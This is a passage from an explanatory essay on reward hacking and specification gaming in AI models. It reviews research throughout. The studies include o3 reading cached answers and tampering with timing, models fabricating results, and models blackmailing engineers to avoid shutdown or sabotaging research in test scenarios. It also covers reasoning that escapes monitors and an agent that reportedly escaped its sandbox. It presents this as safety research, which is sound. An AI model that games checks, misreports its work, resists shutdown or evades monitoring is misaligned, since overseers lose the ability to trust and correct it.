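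One task was to write a program that ran as fast as possible. The program o3 wrote took the answer that the scoring software had already worked out instead of calculating it, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

Ten answers are a small sample. A model that would say "no" only three-quarters of the time would still say it ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests. A bigger worry is that the question itself invites a confession, but on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its cheating did match what the user wanted. Those answers make its "no" more informative, and they also mean that some of the cheating may have been an honest misreading. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to look up stored answers that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking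 because they looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether they were really cheating.

A model might also recognise a problem when asked about it but not consider it while working. METR therefore added instructions to another task's prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

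People who did METR's tasks earned more money for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

In terms of the four achievements, o3 could state the user's intention on at least one task, but that intention did not control what it did. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so the result does not show whether it was pursuing reward. METR thinks the tests resemble training environments that rewarded high scores more than those that rewarded following instructions. The model may also have treated some tasks as puzzles in which any way of getting a high score was fair.

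### Training that makes the knowledge clearer

Beigi and colleagues' experiments with flawed programming tests show how such knowledge can develop. At step 40, a model defended 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct solutions and admitted that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and admitted that 74% were wrong.

The same researchers then replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. Within 20 steps the cheating rate fell from 40% to 6%, and it later reached 3%. But when questioned, the model could still explain how a wrong program might pass the flawed tests about as well as before. After 80 steps of accurate reward, the researchers brought the flawed tests back. The model returned to regular cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

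Keeping the knowledge is not wrong, since a good programmer also knows how to fool a set of tests. But the experiment shows that developers cannot infer from a low cheating rate under an accurate reward how the model will act when the reward becomes inaccurate again. The experiment used only known loopholes in one kind of task, so the speed of the relapse may differ elsewhere.

The reasoning that the model wrote while solving the tasks showed only part of this knowledge. It left out about a third of the loopholes that the model could explain when asked directly.

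### Before and after reasoning training

METR did not compare o3 with an earlier version, so its results cannot show what caused the cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of openly released models. The second model in each pair is the first after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

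They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers and users would not want. Three involve coding or a command line, and in those the honest way to a full score is closed, for example because one of the tests is wrong or one of the task descriptions is missing. The others look more like office work. In one, the model answers customers' questions and must end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers simulated friendly and hostile customers and measured how much more often the model left out the link for the hostile ones:

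gaming rate = max(0, omission rate for hostile customers − omission rate for friendly customers)

If a model leaves out the link for 40% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 30%. Comparing the two groups separates self-interested omission from forgetfulness, which should affect both equally. A model that treats everyone alike can still score slightly above zero by chance, because negative differences count as zero. In another setting, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant.

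The rate of specification gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The smallest rise came from a pair in which the first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and the other three pairs rose by at least 56%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Office tasks were probably rare in the training, so the 43% rise is better evidence that the tendency carries over to new kinds of work.

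Some of the increase may come from greater ability, because the models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to reach the point where they could cheat. After reasoning training, the models more often mentioned that they could get a high score without doing the task, but the earlier models may have noticed this too without writing it down. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether training had rewarded similar tricks or had only taught the models a style of reasoning that leads them to such tricks.

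*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a similar comparison using longer tasks that a model could complete honestly. DeepSeek-V3 took improper shortcuts 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining but learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Because the two models differ in all their later training, Thaman presents this as a strong association, not proof that reinforcement learning was the cause.

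That 23-fold difference is far larger than the 56% rise that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The two studies used different tasks, and ratios are unstable when the starting rate is close to zero. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was also trained further on examples and human preferences. That training may have restrained R1, although neither study tested this.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this result. Thaman tested thirteen models, including several others trained to reason, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no improper shortcuts. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A model may behave as its designers intended only while it can solve the task honestly, much as the CoinRun agent seemed to be pursuing the coin while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

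Thaman also found that 72% of the shortcut episodes included an explicit justification, and models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. One model made up plausible results for a task and described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. It is hard to classify such a model as either knowing or not knowing what the user wanted, because it has enough information to see that the user wanted real results, but its reasoning concludes that the shortcut is allowed.

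### Instructions and opportunities

Instructions reduced gaming more in the eight settings than they had with o3. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed before. Gaming dropped almost to zero in a setting where the model had to reach a sales target, but fell much less in the programming settings.

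METR had told o3 in general terms not to cheat, whereas these instructions named the forbidden action. A specific instruction leaves less room for deciding that a shortcut is acceptable. Real users seldom know which shortcuts to forbid, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. Still, clearer information about the intention was enough to change what many models did, even though the score for cheating stayed the same. This counts against the idea that models ignore what people want whenever doing so would raise their score.

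In the three settings where the task was impossible, the researchers also tried offering a way to skip the problem or stop. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok 4 then cheated much less, while the other models cheated as often as before or slightly more. Some models seem to cheat partly because they treat an unfinished task as the worst possible outcome.

All six models that the researchers tested at different levels of reasoning effort gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If cheating were merely a reflex, a well-meaning model should have cheated less at high effort, because extra reasoning would have given it more chances to stop itself.

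Developers can also remove opportunities for improper shortcuts. When Thaman restricted access to files and scoring code that the models did not need, the rate of such shortcuts fell by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Restricting access makes a system more useful, but it does not change what the system would do if it found another weakness.

### How lessons spread

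In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They trained a model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests and gave it hints about the exploits. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that had nothing to do with programming and that the training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and sometimes pretended to share its trainers' aims.

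The usual explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model rewarded for cheating becomes more like a character who does both. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks, which changed what the cheating meant. The model cheated as before, but it mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

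The results of this technique, called inoculation prompting, are strong evidence that a model's understanding of intentions affects what it learns. The model's actions and rewards were much the same with and without permission to cheat, but the permission meant that cheating no longer went against the designers' wishes, and this changed how the model behaved elsewhere. The CoastRunners agent could not have responded to such a difference.

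In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and ran the training several times under each condition. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which another AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour. The other two come from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

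Models that learned to cheat without permission scored clearly higher on this measure, while models that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The effect may not hold for all models, since Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute saw no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

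Permission in the prompt works only if the developer controls the training in which the model learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny tested whether training could put the permission in the model's weights instead. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained the model on these documents, then ran the same reinforcement learning.

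The model had accepted the message by every ordinary check. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating programs. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The four runs that started with the documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five that started without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of the four document-trained runs having the four highest scores.

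Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and wrongdoing by discussing the two together so often. They also tried to create a link that the model did not already have, using about 19,000 other documents that described cheating models as judging actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and the same reinforcement learning, the model more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Training on documents could therefore add an association, but it failed to undo one that pretraining had presumably built from far more text.

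The result complicates efforts to find out what a model believes, because the model stated the new view consistently, even under pressure, while the old association still determined what it learned next. The study used one model, one set of tasks and a modest amount of text, and developers of large models can train on far more. Still, it shows that a model's sincere-looking answer about what is acceptable can be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

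Beigi and colleagues found a related pattern in their programming experiments. Across the saved versions of their models, the ability to recognise and explain flaws in the tests accounted for 77% of the variation in misbehaviour on unrelated questions. Both rose during training, which alone can produce such a correlation, but the ability rose about 45 training steps earlier.

### Teaching the reasons

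If bad lessons spread beyond the tasks that taught them, good lessons might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would make good lessons spread this way. They started from a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model worked as an agent inside a company, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime.

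They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, kept only responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The actions in these examples were no better than before, but the model now explained why it was refusing. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

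Another set of examples was much less like the test. In each one, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and asks the model for advice. The model has nothing to gain and no action to take.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
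| Good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the result of the most extensive direct training with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on broader automated tests that resembled neither kind of training. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

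One plausible explanation is that reasons narrow down what an example could mean. Ten thousand refusals fit "treat people decently" and "do nothing suspicious when a story mentions a shutdown" equally well. An explanation that mentions the harm to the victim favours the first lesson, much as moving the coin favoured "get the coin". However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. A model drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, although the drafts were also ethical advice. The reasoning's agreement with the constitution seems to have mattered at least as much as its presence.

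Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they often narrated what the character was thinking. None of the stories targeted blackmail. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models that had otherwise received only a small amount of general fine-tuning. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it.

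The stories may work because, in an unfamiliar situation, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, and much of that comes from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Part of the good behaviour was therefore tied to the Claude character and did not extend to everything the model could do. Even after training on the constitution, models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

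The models trained on the constitution documents also kept their advantage when Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, by contrast, the training that followed the documents rewarded the model for cheating. Kutasov's experiment therefore shows that values taught through documents survive later training that agrees with them, but not that they would survive training that rewards the model for ignoring them. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

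Others have had less success with documents. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared after later training or in more realistic tests. The results might differ because of the documents, the later training or the tests, but no study has yet compared these directly.

### Intent as a written aim

OpenAI now puts the user's intention at the centre of its written aims. On 29 October 2026, it published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. Literal wishes failed in the older debate because of the same gap in instructions, and OpenAI's answer relies on the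 kind of understanding that Bensinger's first programmers could not assume.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". This faithfulness is limited by firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. A new passage explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style.

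A specification describes how a model should behave, and the experiments with cheating models show how far actual behaviour can fall short. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring other training methods to help them absorb the principles. A model that fully understood the document could still cheat as o3 did.

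Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are already obvious on several grounds. This is a serious weakness if a model trains on them. An example in which honesty, the user's wishes and OpenAI's rules all support the same reply is like a level with the coin at the far right, because the model cannot learn from it which of them to follow when they conflict.

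Anthropic's researchers are also cautious about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had reported training that generalised well. The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov's direct training on test scenarios generalised badly, and "often" does not rule out methods that work. Lindsey's remark is a judgement from experience rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates failures in Anthropic's current models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

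Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes will make experiments like METR's harder to interpret. o3's written reasoning described its cheating openly, but a newer model that writes nothing about cheating may still be cheating. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to detect unwritten reasoning directly in the activations.

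### Measuring the gap between request and action

These studies measure different things, so their rates are hard to compare. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, writing on Schneier on Security, propose a common measure they call the Genie coefficient. It would express the gap between what a user asked an AI agent to do and what the agent did. The standard is how a reasonable person would have understood the request, so people have to judge at least some of the results.

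Schneier and Raghavan describe two ways an agent can behave like a genie. It can follow the literal request but miss its purpose, as when someone asks it to deal with spam calls and it changes their phone number. It can also achieve exactly what the user wanted by unacceptable means. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers in an online queue. They do not count ordinary mistakes, such as reporting figures for the wrong quarter.

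They want each test to include tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. A test might also give the same request in several contexts that call for different responses, to expose an agent that has learned a fixed habit. The score should weight failures by the harm they cause. Suppose that over 100 tasks, one agent makes five harmless misreadings, each weighted 1, and another makes a single mistake weighted 50. Their average scores are 0.05 and 0.5, so the second agent does worse, although a simple count of failures would rank it better.

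Schneier and Raghavan would also judge an agent by its worst behaviour. An agent that does something unacceptable in 2% of attempts has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts, so a good average can hide a failure that regular users will eventually meet. The measure must also include whether the agent does the job, so that it can't earn a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions. Tests should run the same model with different tools and amounts of freedom, because the surrounding software affects what it can do.

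Such tests carry some risk. Schneier and Raghavan recommend running them in a safe copy of a real system, but a reader replied that isolating an agent is difficult. OpenAI had disclosed that same week that models in a security test had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

The Genie coefficient describes behaviour, so by itself it cannot show whether an agent misunderstood the user's intention or disregarded it. Testers could find out by giving each request to another copy of the same model and asking only what the user would want and which shortcuts would be unacceptable. If the copy answers wrongly, the model needs better understanding or clearer requests. If the copy answers correctly but the agent still takes an unacceptable shortcut, explaining the request again may not help. Testers should use a separate copy because asking the agent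 itself just before it starts work could remind it of the intention and change what it does.
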